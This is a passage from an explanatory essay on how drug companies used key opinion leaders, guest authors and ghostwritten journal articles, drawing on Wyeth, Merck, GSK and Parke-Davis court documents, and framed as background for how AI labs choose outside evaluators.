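# Key opinion leaders and ghostwritten publications in pharmaceutical marketing, and what they imply for AI labs' choice of outside researchers

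## Who key opinion leaders, guest authors and ghostwriters are

Doctors decide what to prescribe based partly on medical journals, conference talks and the advice of colleagues they respect. Drug companies have tried to influence all three. They paid respected physicians to speak and advise, and they hired firms to write journal articles that professors then signed. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from lawsuits that patients brought after a drug harmed them. AI companies now face a comparable choice when they decide which outside researchers may study a model before its release, and medicine has a long record of what can happen when a company picks the experts who judge its products.

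A key opinion leader is a physician or academic whom a company cultivates because colleagues follow his or her judgment. Some are ordinary clinicians hired to give talks to small groups. For large campaigns, according to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, companies want well-known figures who are good at getting a message across to their peers. These people consult, lecture, run courses for practising doctors, conduct clinical trials and occasionally speak for the company at a regulator's hearing. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* examines a 2002 internal email in which an employee of Janssen, which sold the opioid Duragesic, listed for her colleagues the ways such advocates were useful. Besides speaking well of the drug, they could warn the company of forthcoming publications, keep it informed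 about their own institutions and help to write treatment guidelines.

Opinion leaders traditionally earned their standing through original research, textbooks, committee work and years of teaching. Some critics now assert that drug companies and specialised consulting firms manufacture that standing. *Conflicts of Interest in “Throwaway” Dermatology Publications* reports this claim without testing it. If companies supply the trial roles, publications and platforms that build a doctor's reputation, rather than only hiring people who are already eminent, then colleagues who defer to that doctor are deferring in part to the company's choice.

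A guest author lends a company a reputation in print, as an opinion leader does in person. Guest authors are named as authors of an article although they did not contribute enough to deserve it. Ghostwriters do substantial work on an article that does not mention them. The two often occur together but need not, as the Toronto law professors Stern and Lemmens (2011) explain in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*. A head of department who claims authorship of every paper from the department is a guest author even when no ghostwriter is involved. If a university group hires a professional to write up its own data and forgets to acknowledge her, she is a ghostwriter even when the article has no guest author. This second case troubles Stern and Lemmens less, because the researchers still control the data and the analysis, and an acknowledgement fixes the problem. They worry about research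 under a company's control, where a hidden writer inserts the marketing message and an academic signs the article.

The psychiatrist David Healy received an invitation of this sort. According to *Medical Ghost-Writing* (Langdon-Neuner, 2008), a drug company sent him a finished review article and asked him to approve it and put his name on it. He thought it exaggerated the drug's merits and sent back his own version. The company said his version left out important commercial points, and the original later appeared in a journal under another scientist's name.

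The word "ghostwriting" has several meanings. In ordinary usage a ghostwriter writes a book for which someone else takes credit, and the arrangement need not be secret. Langdon-Neuner, who edited the journal of the European Medical Writers Association, notes that in medicine secrecy became central to the meaning. A 2001 definition covered anyone who helped with the writing, did not qualify as an author and was not acknowledged, which would include an editor who corrected a foreign researcher's English. Later researchers extended the term to unnamed statisticians and people who drafted a trial's protocol, and many commentators now use it for any undisclosed influence from industry. A survey that counts unnamed statisticians will report far more ghostwriting than one that counts only unnamed writers, so their figures may not be comparable. The most workable definition is substantial writing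 or research by someone the paper neither names as an author nor acknowledges.

### The parties to a ghostwritten article

A typical case involves five parties. The drug company decides what it wants doctors to believe and pays for the work. It usually hires a medical communications company, which plans articles and conference presentations, drafts them and finds academics to sign them. The trade calls this scheduling of articles around marketing messages "publication planning". *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) describes how the planners chose the topic and the argument, and sometimes wrote the text, before they chose an author. Fugh-Berman worked from the files of Wyeth, which made the menopause drug Prempro. She had access to them as a paid expert witness in lawsuits over the drug.

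The academic gains a publication, which counts towards promotion, grants and standing in the field. The academic may not be paid for signing; Fugh-Berman found no evidence in the Wyeth files that anyone was. The journal gains an article under a respected name and, sometimes, income. Stern and Lemmens note that journals earn significant sums from advertising and from selling reprints, copies of single articles that companies buy in bulk for their sales staff to hand out. Many journals also publish supplements, separately bound issues which companies often sponsor and outside experts rarely review.

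The prescribing doctor sees only the finished article and assumes that the people named on it designed the study, analysed the data and wrote the text or, in a review, reached the conclusions themselves. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* treats these assumptions as the substance of academic authorship, and a ghostwritten paper depends on readers making them.

### Why a company wants an academic's name

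Doctors discount what a company tells them about its own drug, and companies know it. Langdon-Neuner reports that readers are also more sceptical of articles that declare a company's involvement. When an academic signs an article and the company's role isn't visible, readers lose that reason to discount it. DesignWrite, the communications company that Wyeth used most, assured its client that research showed "high clinician reliance on journal articles for credible product information". This was a sales pitch, so it is good evidence of what the client was buying but weak evidence of how much doctors rely on journal articles.

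Journal articles are also useful in court. Under the standard that the US Supreme Court set in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, peer-reviewed publication is one factor that helps make a scientific claim admissible as evidence. A company sued over a drug's safety can therefore use the published literature in its defence, and Stern and Lemmens add that guest authors can cite the same articles to establish themselves as expert witnesses.

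In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may generally prescribe it for other uses if they judge that a patient needs it, which is known as off-label use, but the manufacturer may not promote it for them. Technically, the law bars a company from selling a drug that it intends for an unapproved use, and the FDA can infer that intention from the company's claims about the drug. The FDA's reason is that a drug proven safe and effective for one condition may not be so for another. Its guidance document *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) describes how doctors once widely believed that drugs which suppressed minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive. Published sources recommended the treatment. When the National Institutes of Health ran a controlled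 trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but the patients who took them died at two and a half times the rate of the others.

A journal article may discuss an off-label use freely because the law does not treat the article as promotion. Fugh-Berman quotes a trade publication that recommended peer-reviewed articles to drug companies as "shelter from often-stormy regulatory waters". A company that could not advertise Prempro as protection against dementia could still pay to have an article drafted suggesting that it was.

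That protection covers the article but only partly covers what the company does with it. If a sales representative gives a doctor a reprint about an unapproved use, the FDA may treat that as evidence of what the company intends. In its 2025 guidance, which binds neither companies nor the agency, the FDA says it will not treat the reprint alone as such evidence if the company meets certain conditions. The article should be scientifically sound, complete and peer-reviewed, in an independent journal with a public policy on conflicts of interest. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, and should identify any author or other contributor it employed or paid at the time, so far as it could reasonably know. A company that distributes a ghostwritten review without disclosing the writer it hired loses that assurance, since it can hardly claim not to have known about the writer.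 The law firm Duane Morris quotes an earlier FDA guidance, from January 2009, as advising companies not to distribute medical reference works written at a manufacturer's request. The ghostwritten reviews that Fugh-Berman lists from the Wyeth files date from 1998 to 2005, before either guidance.

The FDA's stated reason for its lenience towards reprints is that journal articles get at least some editing by an independent publisher, whose business does not depend on sales of the drug. When an article is ghostwritten, its publisher is still independent of the drug company, but its text is not.

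### Trial reports, reviews and commentaries

Publication planners distinguish primary publications, which report the results of a clinical trial, from secondary ones, which include later analyses of the data and reviews of a drug or a disease. A primary publication requires a trial, and the trial's data limit what the report can claim. Companies can still slant the report. Wyeth's marketing staff, for example, wanted one set of unwelcome measurements kept out of a lead paper. But a trial that found no benefit is hard to present as one that did.

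A narrative review gives its writer more freedom to choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give each, and it often ends with advice to clinicians. If a large randomized trial found unfavorable results for a drug, the writer can set it beside a dozen weaker observational studies with favorable results and call the evidence inconsistent. Each sentence may be defensible on its own, and readers who haven't gone through the same studies can't easily notice how the selection shaped the conclusion. Commentaries and editorials, which tell doctors directly what to do, allow even more freedom because journals usually publish them without peer review.

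In one document, DesignWrite recommended reviews as a means to "Disseminate messages that fill the gaps not addressed by current studies". Fugh-Berman's list of ghostwritten reviews includes articles that proposed hormone therapy to prevent Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, failing eyesight and wrinkles, none of which the FDA had approved it for. Where trial evidence was missing or unfavourable, a review under a professor's name was the company's best way to spread its message.

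### What counts as authorship, and what a medical writer properly does

Most medical journals that have a rule on authorship take it, in whole or part, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The current text, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, sets four conditions, and an author must meet every one:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
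2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Older articles on ghostwriting, including those by Langdon-Neuner and by Stern and Lemmens, list only three authorship criteria because the ICMJE had not yet added accountability. The ICMJE now doesn't allow chatbots to be listed as authors because they cannot be accountable for the work. In January 2026 it also added a section on data. When academics write with people from outside academia, ICMJE (2026) asks that at least one of the academics has had access to the primary data and can take part in the analysis.

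Under the ICMJE criteria, a professor who helped to interpret the results and seriously criticised a draft can qualify as an author without writing any of the paper. On Stern and Lemmens's reading, one who read the draft and offered only a few minor comments does not qualify, and many guest authors do no more than that. Whether someone qualifies can therefore depend on the quality of their comments, which readers cannot see and editors seldom can. The ICMJE leaves the decision to the authors and expects their institutions, rather than the journal, to investigate disputes.

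Under the same text, writing assistance does not by itself earn authorship, but the paper should acknowledge it. Plenty of this work is honest. Medical writers, most of whom have doctorates, pull together data from trials that ran at many hospitals, prepare the tables and graphs, and write the applications to regulators and the articles that follow. Langdon-Neuner says that companies use them mainly because they do this work quickly and well, and that busy researchers rarely had any training in writing papers.

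People in the field disagree about how far that help may go. The 2003 version of Good Publication Practice, a voluntary code for drug companies, allowed writers to draft trial reports in close consultation with the authors if the paper acknowledged the writers, but described it as inappropriate for them to draft editorials or opinion pieces. David Sharp, a former editor of *The Lancet*, wanted to outlaw any first draft that the writer's employer saw and shaped before the named author did. The editors of the journal *PLoS Medicine* (2009) were stricter still in *Ghostwriting*, calling for no tolerance of writers who did more than provide technical support such as copyediting. Reviews have no new data to analyse, so whoever searches the literature and drafts the argument has done most of the intellectual work. The European Medical Writers Association has warned its members that a writer who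 does an extensive search for a review may qualify as an author of it.

A missing acknowledgement does not prove that anyone was marketing a drug. Langdon-Neuner suspects that some authors are embarrassed to admit they had help, that others fear a journal will reject the paper, and that many do not know the rule. At one university faculty, 50 of the 66 researchers questioned had never heard of the ICMJE criteria. She also lists stealth marketing as a reason and does not play it down, though her position in the medical writers' association gives her some interest in the innocent explanations. An acknowledgement can also tell readers too little. *Science* criticised a review article in *Neuropsychopharmacology* that thanked a medical writer for "editorial support" with early drafts and disclosed a grant from the company Cyberonics, but did not state that Cyberonics had paid the writer.

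### How company files become public

Outsiders can rarely tell that an article was ghostwritten. Cases come to light when an employee turns whistleblower, when an academic like Healy refuses and talks about it, or when a court makes a company hand over its documents. Court cases have yielded by far the most detail. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage known as discovery. A patient who sues a company for hiding a drug's risks can obtain its emails, contracts and marketing plans. The patient's lawyers and the experts they hire may read these documents, but they often stay confidential unless a judge orders otherwise.

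Wyeth's files show the steps involved in ghostwriting. More than 14,000 people sued over breast cancers that developed while they were taking Prempro. During discovery, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Jim Szaller, found documents detailing the ghostwriting. *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* then intervened to ask for their release, arguing that ghostwriting endangered public health. On July 24, 2009, a federal judge in Little Rock, Arkansas, granted their motions and a similar one from the women's lawyers. About 1,500 documents became public a week later and are now available online.

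The people who wrote these emails were doing their jobs, not writing for the public, so the emails are a better guide to how the work was done than anything the company or the professors said afterwards. They are a poor guide to how common the practice was, because lawyers suing over drugs that have injured people request the papers that help their case, and a judge releases only some of what they find. Fugh-Berman listed only articles for which the public files held extensive documentation of ghostwriting. She suspected that there were many more, but she could not tell how many from the files.

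## Court documents on how articles were written and authors recruited

The Wyeth files contain plans, drafts and emails for dozens of articles. Fugh-Berman follows none of them through every stage, but she comes close with *Progestins and breast cancer*, a review published under John Eden's name in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* in May 2003. Emails about other Wyeth articles cover the stages missing from its record.

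Prempro combines two hormones, estrogen and a progestin. In 1975 researchers linked estrogen alone to an eightfold increase in cancer of the womb lining, and manufacturers later added a progestin to counteract that effect. Evidence that the progestin caused breast cancer would have threatened the combination.

### One review, from planning meeting to publication

In a 1997 publication plan for Wyeth's estrogen products, DesignWrite proposed presenting menopause as a source of serious illness and hormone treatment as beneficial in heart disease, osteoporosis, Alzheimer's disease and colon cancer. In another 1997 document, it described hormone therapy as "a drug in search of a disease". Wyeth's marketing department met every month to discuss strategy and outlines. In 2002, Wyeth's managers told the publication committee to increase the number of positive articles and publish at least one study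 a month. A committee can increase the number of positive articles by commissioning favorable reviews, even though it can't guarantee favorable trial results.

According to notes from a planning meeting on June 15, 2000, someone suggested Eden for an article on breast cancer "questioning the role of progestins as a causative factor". The planners had chosen the article's conclusion before they had an author. The ghostwriter then received a project assignment form that listed points to cover, including "why progestins may not be responsible for the incidence of breast cancer" in women taking hormones. The published review describes the results of epidemiologic studies as inconsistent and adds that "mechanistic studies have not provided a physiologic foundation to implicate progestin" in the disease. By the time it appeared, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial in healthy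 women, had reported that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

The match between the form and the published sentence is good evidence that the ghostwriter delivered what the planners had ordered, but not that Eden disagreed with it. He may have doubted the role of progestins all along, and that may be why someone suggested him.

DesignWrite usually wrote a first draft, sent it to Wyeth, and worked the company's comments into a second draft. After Wyeth had approved the article, DesignWrite sent it to the academic who was to sign it, though some academics saw an outline earlier. DesignWrite then worked any comments from the academic into a third draft and helped submit the article to a journal.

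Fugh-Berman found that DesignWrite charged Wyeth $20,000 each for 20 reviews assigned in 1997, a price that later rose to $25,000. DesignWrite also charged $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro, $4,000 for a conference abstract, and $10,000 to edit a manuscript that someone else had written. The philosopher Leemon McHenry, in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, puts the usual range in the trade at $18,000 to $40,000 per manuscript. He also reports that Wyeth paid another firm, Excerpta Medica, $200,000 to draft ten articles promoting obesity treatment while Wyeth was selling the diet drug combination fen-phen.

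Some manuscripts reached an advanced stage without an author. *Ghostwriting*, by the editors of *PLoS Medicine*, highlights a November 2003 email about Totelle, another Wyeth hormone product. In it, a DesignWrite writer thanked her colleagues for approving the manuscripts and complained that one manuscript could not move forward because nobody had told her who the authors were. Planners also moved academics between articles. One moved a Dr. Creasman from a paper on basic science to a handout for patients.

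In 1999, Wyeth employee Gerald Burr answered a colleague who had asked whether the company could reuse papers it had already commissioned. Burr said they could not just put another name on a published article, but they could give new authors the draft Karen Mittleman of DesignWrite had written, without the first author's changes, and have them modify it. "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication," he wrote, and he supplied five drafts. He also asked his colleague to tell Mittleman about the plan, so that she could warn them if it would anger any of the American authors.

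*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that communications companies commonly removed the title page naming the company and the writer before giving the lead author the paper and a cover letter to submit to a journal. A former medical writer said that agencies also removed these names from the electronic files.

When reviewers objected, DesignWrite's ghostwriters prepared the replies. One reviewer wanted a change to the statement that there was no definitive causal link between estrogen and breast cancer. The ghostwriter refused and called the interpretation "well documented". Another ghostwriter asked the academic how to answer a reviewer, and the academic sent a slide that could serve as a figure, saying it needed tidying. Peer review is supposed to test whether authors can defend what they have written, but in these cases writers paid by the manufacturer prepared the defense.

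A federal appeals court stated in 2009 that the true author of Eden's review was a technical writing company, hired to produce a manuscript for Wyeth's approval and Eden's editing. A 2010 staff report for the US Senate Finance Committee listed the review among articles that Wyeth had paid DesignWrite to outline and draft. The journal's publisher, however, told Eden the same year that it had investigated and did not believe the article was ghostwritten. Fugh-Berman, who reports all three opinions, does not give the publisher's reasons. The publisher may have given weight to Eden's editing. But if DesignWrite produced the manuscript, as the court stated, and the article did not name the company, then the article was ghostwritten even if Eden edited it carefully.

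### Messages that followed the company's plans

Eden could have agreed with the message Wyeth planned for him, and the same goes for most of the pairs of planned and published sentences that Fugh-Berman collected. One case is harder to explain by agreement alone. Wyeth wanted doctors to doubt raloxifene, a rival osteoporosis drug from a class known as SERMs. A 1999 article under the name of M. Curtis accordingly warned that the balance of risks and benefits for the emerging SERMs needed better evaluation. But Wyeth was also developing its own SERM, and its planners decided that DesignWrite would suggest that "future SERMs may be better". A 2001 article under Curtis's name was enthusiastic about the prospect of future SERMs that would improve on current ones. A doctor could sincerely hold both opinions, but the files show that the planners wanted the optimistic one in print because of Wyeth's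 future products, not any new evidence about SERMs.

Trial reports also had to serve marketing. Wyeth's marketing staff wanted data on a product's metabolic effects left out of a lead paper because, according to a 2003 DesignWrite email, including the data would cause problems with the drug's labeling and make the paper useless for promotion.

Wyeth's largest documented purchase was a journal supplement about breast cancer. In April 2001, Wyeth and DesignWrite held an "Expert Forum on Breast Cancer Health" in Philadelphia. The companies chose the speakers, assigned the topics, and provided a packet of reading and a list of key messages. One message was that the evidence linking hormone treatment to breast cancer was weak. DesignWrite then turned the speakers' slides into articles and submitted them to *Women's Health in Primary Care*. One of the journal's two reviewers later signed a ghostwritten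 article for Wyeth. DesignWrite asked Wyeth's marketing department how to deal with the reviewers' comments.

The planned messages admitted some doubt, which made them more persuasive. Fugh-Berman prints part of the outline for the article by L. Speroff. The article was to acknowledge that recent studies suggested a slightly increased risk from long-term use, and then say that the studies, taken together, failed to prove that hormones were the cause. The published article followed the outline and told clinicians that the findings on long-term use were inconclusive. A Wyeth marketing employee who commented on the supplement's introduction wanted it to acknowledge the recent controversy "unobtrusively", so that physicians would be open to reading it.

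The supplement came with a test that doctors could take for continuing education credit. Based on the supplement's text, the best answer to one question was that hormone treatment lowers the death rate from all causes. Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and the accreditation, or a little over $3 for each of the 128,000 physicians who received a copy. The supplement disclosed an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, which had received $25,000 per article.

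### What the Wyeth authors changed

Only some academics signed what DesignWrite sent them. Mittleman offered Sandra Leiblum, a co-author of a review on sexuality after menopause, an arrangement in which "we become your postdocs", meaning that DesignWrite would do the work of junior researchers and she would keep editorial control. Leiblum asked whether this made her more of an editor than a writer. When the material arrived, she complained that it contained many factual errors and put too much emphasis on hormones and too little on relationships. She would not agree to be an author until DesignWrite made the many changes she wanted.

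Another academic insisted on additions, and DesignWrite told its writer they would probably have to stay. The academic later tried and failed to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. One author sent his manuscript to a journal on his own. DesignWrite then gave him an updated draft, and he agreed to try to include its revisions.

Fugh-Berman concludes that Wyeth generally permitted revisions that left the marketing message intact. In her clearest example, planners at a 2002 meeting let an author shorten a paper on bone loss and make it more practical, as long as it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. Leiblum, however, objected to the message itself and got her changes. Even so, the published article, which she signed with Gloria Bachmann in 2004, linked estrogen loss to lower self-esteem and diminished desire, and Fugh-Berman counts those sentences among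 the marketing messages. Fugh-Berman does not compare the drafts, so it is unclear how much Leiblum changed the text.

Authors who objected may also have received fewer invitations. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports a former medical writer's statement that companies dropped doctors from further projects if they were not "particularly malleable". If that was general practice, the doctors who signed several articles were disproportionately those who had asked for few changes, and companies would have needed to put little pressure on any of them.

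### Merck's articles on Vioxx

A second large collection of documents concerns Merck and its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 amid concern that long-term use raised the risk of heart attack, and patients and their families sued. In April 2008 four physicians led by Joseph Ross, then an instructor at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, published an analysis of Merck's files in the journal *JAMA*. They had been reading the files as witnesses for the plaintiffs, and Ross told The Brown Daily Herald that they "stumbled" on guest authorship while reading about old trials (*Prof finds Merck used ghostwriters*, 2008).

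They searched a database of millions of documents that Merck had handed over for two lawsuits. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the search returned about 20,000 documents related to authorship, and Ross went through every one. His colleagues reviewed a selection. About 250 were relevant, most of them from 1996 to 2004.

For trial reports, Merck's own scientists wrote the manuscript, sometimes with a publishing company, and then recruited academics, who were frequently listed as first and second authors. For reviews, Merck's marketing employees planned the article, hired a company to write it, and recruited an academic, who was commonly the only named author and was offered payment. At Wyeth, by contrast, Fugh-Berman found no sign that authors were paid. Merck's process also put marketing staff in charge of the articles least constrained by data.

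One draft of a trial report listed "External author?" first, followed by several Merck authors. The three outside authors on the published paper were Leon Thal of the University of California at San Diego, Steven Ferris of New York University, and a researcher from a contract research organization. The Chronicle also reports an email in which one Merck scientist told another that he or she should be first author, having done "virtually all of the writing".

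Ross and his colleagues also found an email in which Scientific Therapeutics Information, a medical publishing company, gave Merck a list of eight manuscripts in preparation, each with an intended author and journal. They matched seven of the eight to published reviews, each with a single academic author.

They then looked for financial disclosures in 96 published articles that Merck staff had discussed internally before publication. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. The test for the 72 reviews was easier, since either a statement of Merck's sponsorship or a statement about whether the author had received money was enough, and 36 met it. These figures measure disclosure, not ghostwriting, although some academics on the list reasonably feared that readers would assume all 96 articles were ghostwritten.

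*JAMA* published an article from this system in January 2002. DeAngelis and Fontanarosa (2008), the journal's two senior editors, noted in an editorial that Scientific Therapeutics Information had delivered the manuscript in October 2000 for submission to *JAMA*. The article disclosed that Merck had sponsored the trial. The editors took the case as proof that manipulation can occur even where a journal requires disclosure and monitors it closely.

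### Objections to the Merck study

Merck first attacked the analysts, stating in a press release that the *JAMA* articles were "false, misleading or lack context", that they relied on work by consultants whom trial lawyers had hired, and that the company had no chance to respond before publication. The claim about the consultants was accurate. All four physicians had worked for plaintiffs, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck’s use of ghostwriters criticized*, so had five of the six people who wrote that issue's two studies of Merck. The sixth had testified about the drug's heart risks before a Senate panel.

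Their payment could have influenced which documents they looked for and how they read an ambiguous one, but not what Merck's employees had written years earlier. They also put the documents they had analysed online so a sceptic could check them, and David Fox, the president of the American College of Rheumatology, did. He had an interest too, because the names on the list included members of his college.

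In *A Ghost Appears*, his column in The Rheumatologist, Fox (2008) called ghostwriting unacceptable and did not doubt that it was fairly common. He reported that the database confirmed examples of ghostwriting and of academics wrongly listed as first authors. He then searched it for some of the college's members. One, the sole author of a review, appeared only in a decade-old grant application that a stranger had sent to a different company. The application cited an article by this member but had nothing to do with Vioxx or any other anti-inflammatory drug. Ross and his colleagues had cited another member's review when discussing supplements drafted by publishing companies. Fox found no results for that member's name or the review's title.

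Fox searched for only a small fraction of the names and did not say how many, so his two unsuccessful searches don't yield an error rate. A search by name could also miss a document that referred to an article only by its subject. Still, a leading journal had associated two of his colleagues with ghostwriting, and he could find no document to support this. In The Rheumatologist's *Letters to the Editor* (2008), a reader wrote that Fox should have taken his objections to *JAMA*, where Ross could have answered them. Fox replied that he had sent the editor a copy, and that the document analysis had been "poorly executed".

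Some of the academics defended themselves. In a letter to *JAMA*, a doctor named Hawkey wrote that four of his reviews were on the list because they had appeared in a Merck publication status report, but that independent journals had invited all four and his only contact with Merck had been the usual request for sources. If he was right, the error is easy to understand, because a company tracks articles that may help it, whoever writes them. An article's appearance in a status report therefore does not show that the company wrote it.

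Two authors on the Scientific Therapeutics Information list responded to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Mark Fendrick of the University of Michigan said that he had developed the outline with the publishing company but had written the article himself and had no contact with Merck. Noor Gajraj, formerly of the University of Texas, said that he had written his article alone. Ross found these explanations "hard to believe". Even by Fendrick's account, which conflicts little with the email, a company Merck had hired helped decide the review's structure. Gajraj's account directly contradicts the email. Because the email concerned manuscripts still in preparation, it is strong evidence of a plan but doesn't establish who wrote the final text.

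The "External author?" draft is the most useful case because the academics gave dates. In a letter to *JAMA*, Ferris and two colleagues stated that Thal had helped conceive and design the trial, that Ferris had sat on the committee that checked its main outcome, and that the third outside author, Kirby, had enrolled 109 patients. Merck discussed the results with Thal and Ferris in June and July 2003. Merck's authors wrote the first draft in August, and in September the company formally approached the three academics about being co-authors. The three academics then reviewed the full statistical report and contributed to the revision.

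By that account, Thal was a real contributor and probably met the formal criteria for authorship, so "guest author" seems the wrong description for him. It also confirms, as the placeholder suggests, that Merck wrote the paper before formally asking the outsiders to join it. Readers who saw Thal's name first would have assumed he had led the writing. The two sides disagreed less about the events than about whether working on a trial entitles an academic to be first author of a paper the sponsor drafted.

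Peter Kim, the head of Merck's research laboratories, said that the outside authors on its trial papers were "intimately involved in the studies", but his statement did not cover reviews. In a reply in the Swedish journal Läkartidningen, Merck quoted Claire Bombardier, lead author on its best-known Vioxx trial, who denied that her paper was ghostwritten and said that she had worked on it diligently with her co-authors.

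Merck's outside lawyer, James Fitzpatrick, conceded that an outside company would sometimes compile the literature and write the first draft of a review for Merck. Drug Store News' *Merck refutes allegations of false data, ghostwriting* quotes him comparing this to a professor's use of a research assistant. DesignWrite had made nearly the same comparison when it offered to be Leiblum's postdocs. In KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*, Fitzpatrick added that the academics had taken part in drafting and reviewing the papers. But a research assistant works for the professor, who picks the subject and can reject the conclusion. Merck's marketing employees picked the subject and hired the writer before they approached the professor, and the review would assess Merck's own product.

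*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* also quotes a 2005 newspaper interview with Jeffrey Lisse, whose account does not depend on the plaintiffs' consultants. Lisse was the first author of a paper on a Merck trial called ADVANTAGE, and the paper left out the deaths of some participants. He said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the initial paper, and then sent it to him for editing. When the reporter asked about one woman's death, which people inside Merck had debated, Lisse answered that he had gone with "the cardiovascular data that was presented to me". The only reason he might have had to exaggerate Merck's part was to reduce his own responsibility.

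### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil and Seroxat. Study 329 tested it on adolescents with depression, a use the company could not advertise. The results appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. Martin Keller was the first author, and the article's conclusion was favourable. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the trial had failed on both effectiveness and safety.

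McHenry and a colleague, Jon Jureidini, reconstructed how the paper was written from documents released in a lawsuit. SmithKline Beecham hired Scientific Therapeutics Information, which also worked for Merck. One of the firm's writers produced every draft, starting from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's final study report and revising with limited input from the named authors. The published paper thanked her in small print for "editorial assistance", which would not lead anyone to suspect that she had written all the drafts.

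It is less clear what the named authors saw. McHenry claims that in most cases, if not all, the sponsor gives both the investigators and the ghostwriter summaries rather than the raw data, but he does not document what each of Study 329's authors received. If they too had only a summary, neither they nor the writer could have noticed a fault in how the company had summarized its own trial, however closely they read the drafts. For a trial report, then, who had the data may matter more than who wrote the sentences. SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine off-label, and critics later spent years trying to have it retracted.

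### What a sued company's files can establish

Unrelated companies took the same steps, which is good evidence about how the system worked. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that Pfizer's publication plan for the antidepressant Zoloft included case studies that were already written up but whose authors were still "TBD" (to be determined). SmithKline Beecham hired a public relations firm to write letters to a psychiatric journal defending Paxil under the names of different opinion leaders, and one appeared in modified form. Fugh-Berman quotes a 2004 marketing plan in which Forest Laboratories proposed articles about its antidepressant Lexapro "developed by (or ghostwritten for) thought leaders". People at competing firms treated the practice as routine, so it is hard to blame on one rogue marketing department.

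Files like these are also the best available evidence of intent. A review may favour a drug because its author does or because a marketing committee asked for that message, and nobody could tell which from the published articles alone. The emails and assignment forms can settle the question for a particular article, because employees wrote down their reasons.

The documents can mislead about individuals, as Hawkey's reviews suggest. They come from company files, which hold the company's drafts and emails but mostly no trace of a professor's notes, reading and telephone calls, so the academic's contribution will tend to look smaller than it was. Scrubbing the files has the opposite effect, because it hides the company's part. When the *PLoS Medicine* editors released the Wyeth documents, they cautioned in *Ghostwriting* that ghost authors will not have written every paper in the archive.

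People with a stake in the outcome had also sorted some of this material before researchers used it. Fugh-Berman took the documentation for her comparisons of planned and published messages in the breast cancer supplement and the low-dose Prempro trials from an unpublished manuscript by Jim Szaller, the plaintiffs' lawyer. The underlying documents are public and she cites them by number, so others can check each comparison, but the comparisons don't show how many planned messages never reached print. A study of the seizure drug Neurontin gives some reason for caution, because of the seven published articles that researchers matched to sponsorship through a medical education company, four were favourable and three were neutral.

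The court documents can't establish how common ghostwriting was, because a rate would require a count of all articles on all drugs, including those of companies that nobody sued. Ross told the Chronicle that what he had found in Merck's files was "a widespread practice". He may well have been right, but he could not have known that from 250 documents from one company. The files also don't measure the effect on patients. Fugh-Berman writes that marketing messages in journals almost certainly contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women with no medical need for them. The documents show that 128,000 physicians were on the mailing list for the supplement, but not what those physicians prescribed after reading it.

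## Court documents on how companies chose and built up opinion leaders

Before a company could put a respected doctor's name on an article, it had to find doctors worth cultivating. The fullest record of how one company did this concerns gabapentin, a seizure drug that Parke-Davis sold as Neurontin. The FDA approved it in 1993 only as an additional treatment for one form of epilepsy. According to a University of California press release, *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (Tokar, 2006), nearly nine in ten prescriptions by the end of the decade were for unapproved uses, such as pain, migraine and psychiatric conditions.

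David Franklin, a former employee, sued Parke-Davis in 1996 for promoting those uses. Pfizer, which had since acquired the company, settled in 2004 for $430 million, of which Franklin received $24.6 million (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, 2012). Michael Steinman, a physician, and three colleagues then reviewed the court documents, most of them from 1994 to 1998, in *Narrative review* (2006). One of the four read all the documents, about 8,000 pages according to HealthDay (2006), and the others read a selection. They caution that the plaintiff had submitted most of the material. Steinman and two of his co-authors had also been unpaid expert witnesses for the plaintiff.

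### How Parke-Davis picked its doctors

Parke-Davis identified doctors who already prescribed many seizure drugs and graded them by the dollar value of the prescriptions they might write. It also looked for doctors who could influence how their colleagues used gabapentin. Staff called the most prominent of these doctors at major medical centres "thought leaders" or "movers and shakers". Steinman's paper describes 40 of them.

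The company looked for favourable views as well as reputation. One medical education firm had a policy of searching the literature before the meetings it organised to find out who wrote favourable articles on the planned topics. *The Stealth Marketing of Neurontin* (2006), a blog post that quotes Steinman's paper at length, also reproduces a memo about a pain symposium at a university hospital. The writer expected to fund the symposium with an "unrestricted educational grant", expected the organisers to discuss Neurontin in return, and noted that they already had "a very favorable outlook" on the drug.

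These doctors did not need persuading, so the company could spend its money on getting them heard. A favourable lecture by a paid speaker is therefore weak evidence that the payment changed the speaker's opinion. The speaker might have said the same thing unpaid, though perhaps to a much smaller audience.

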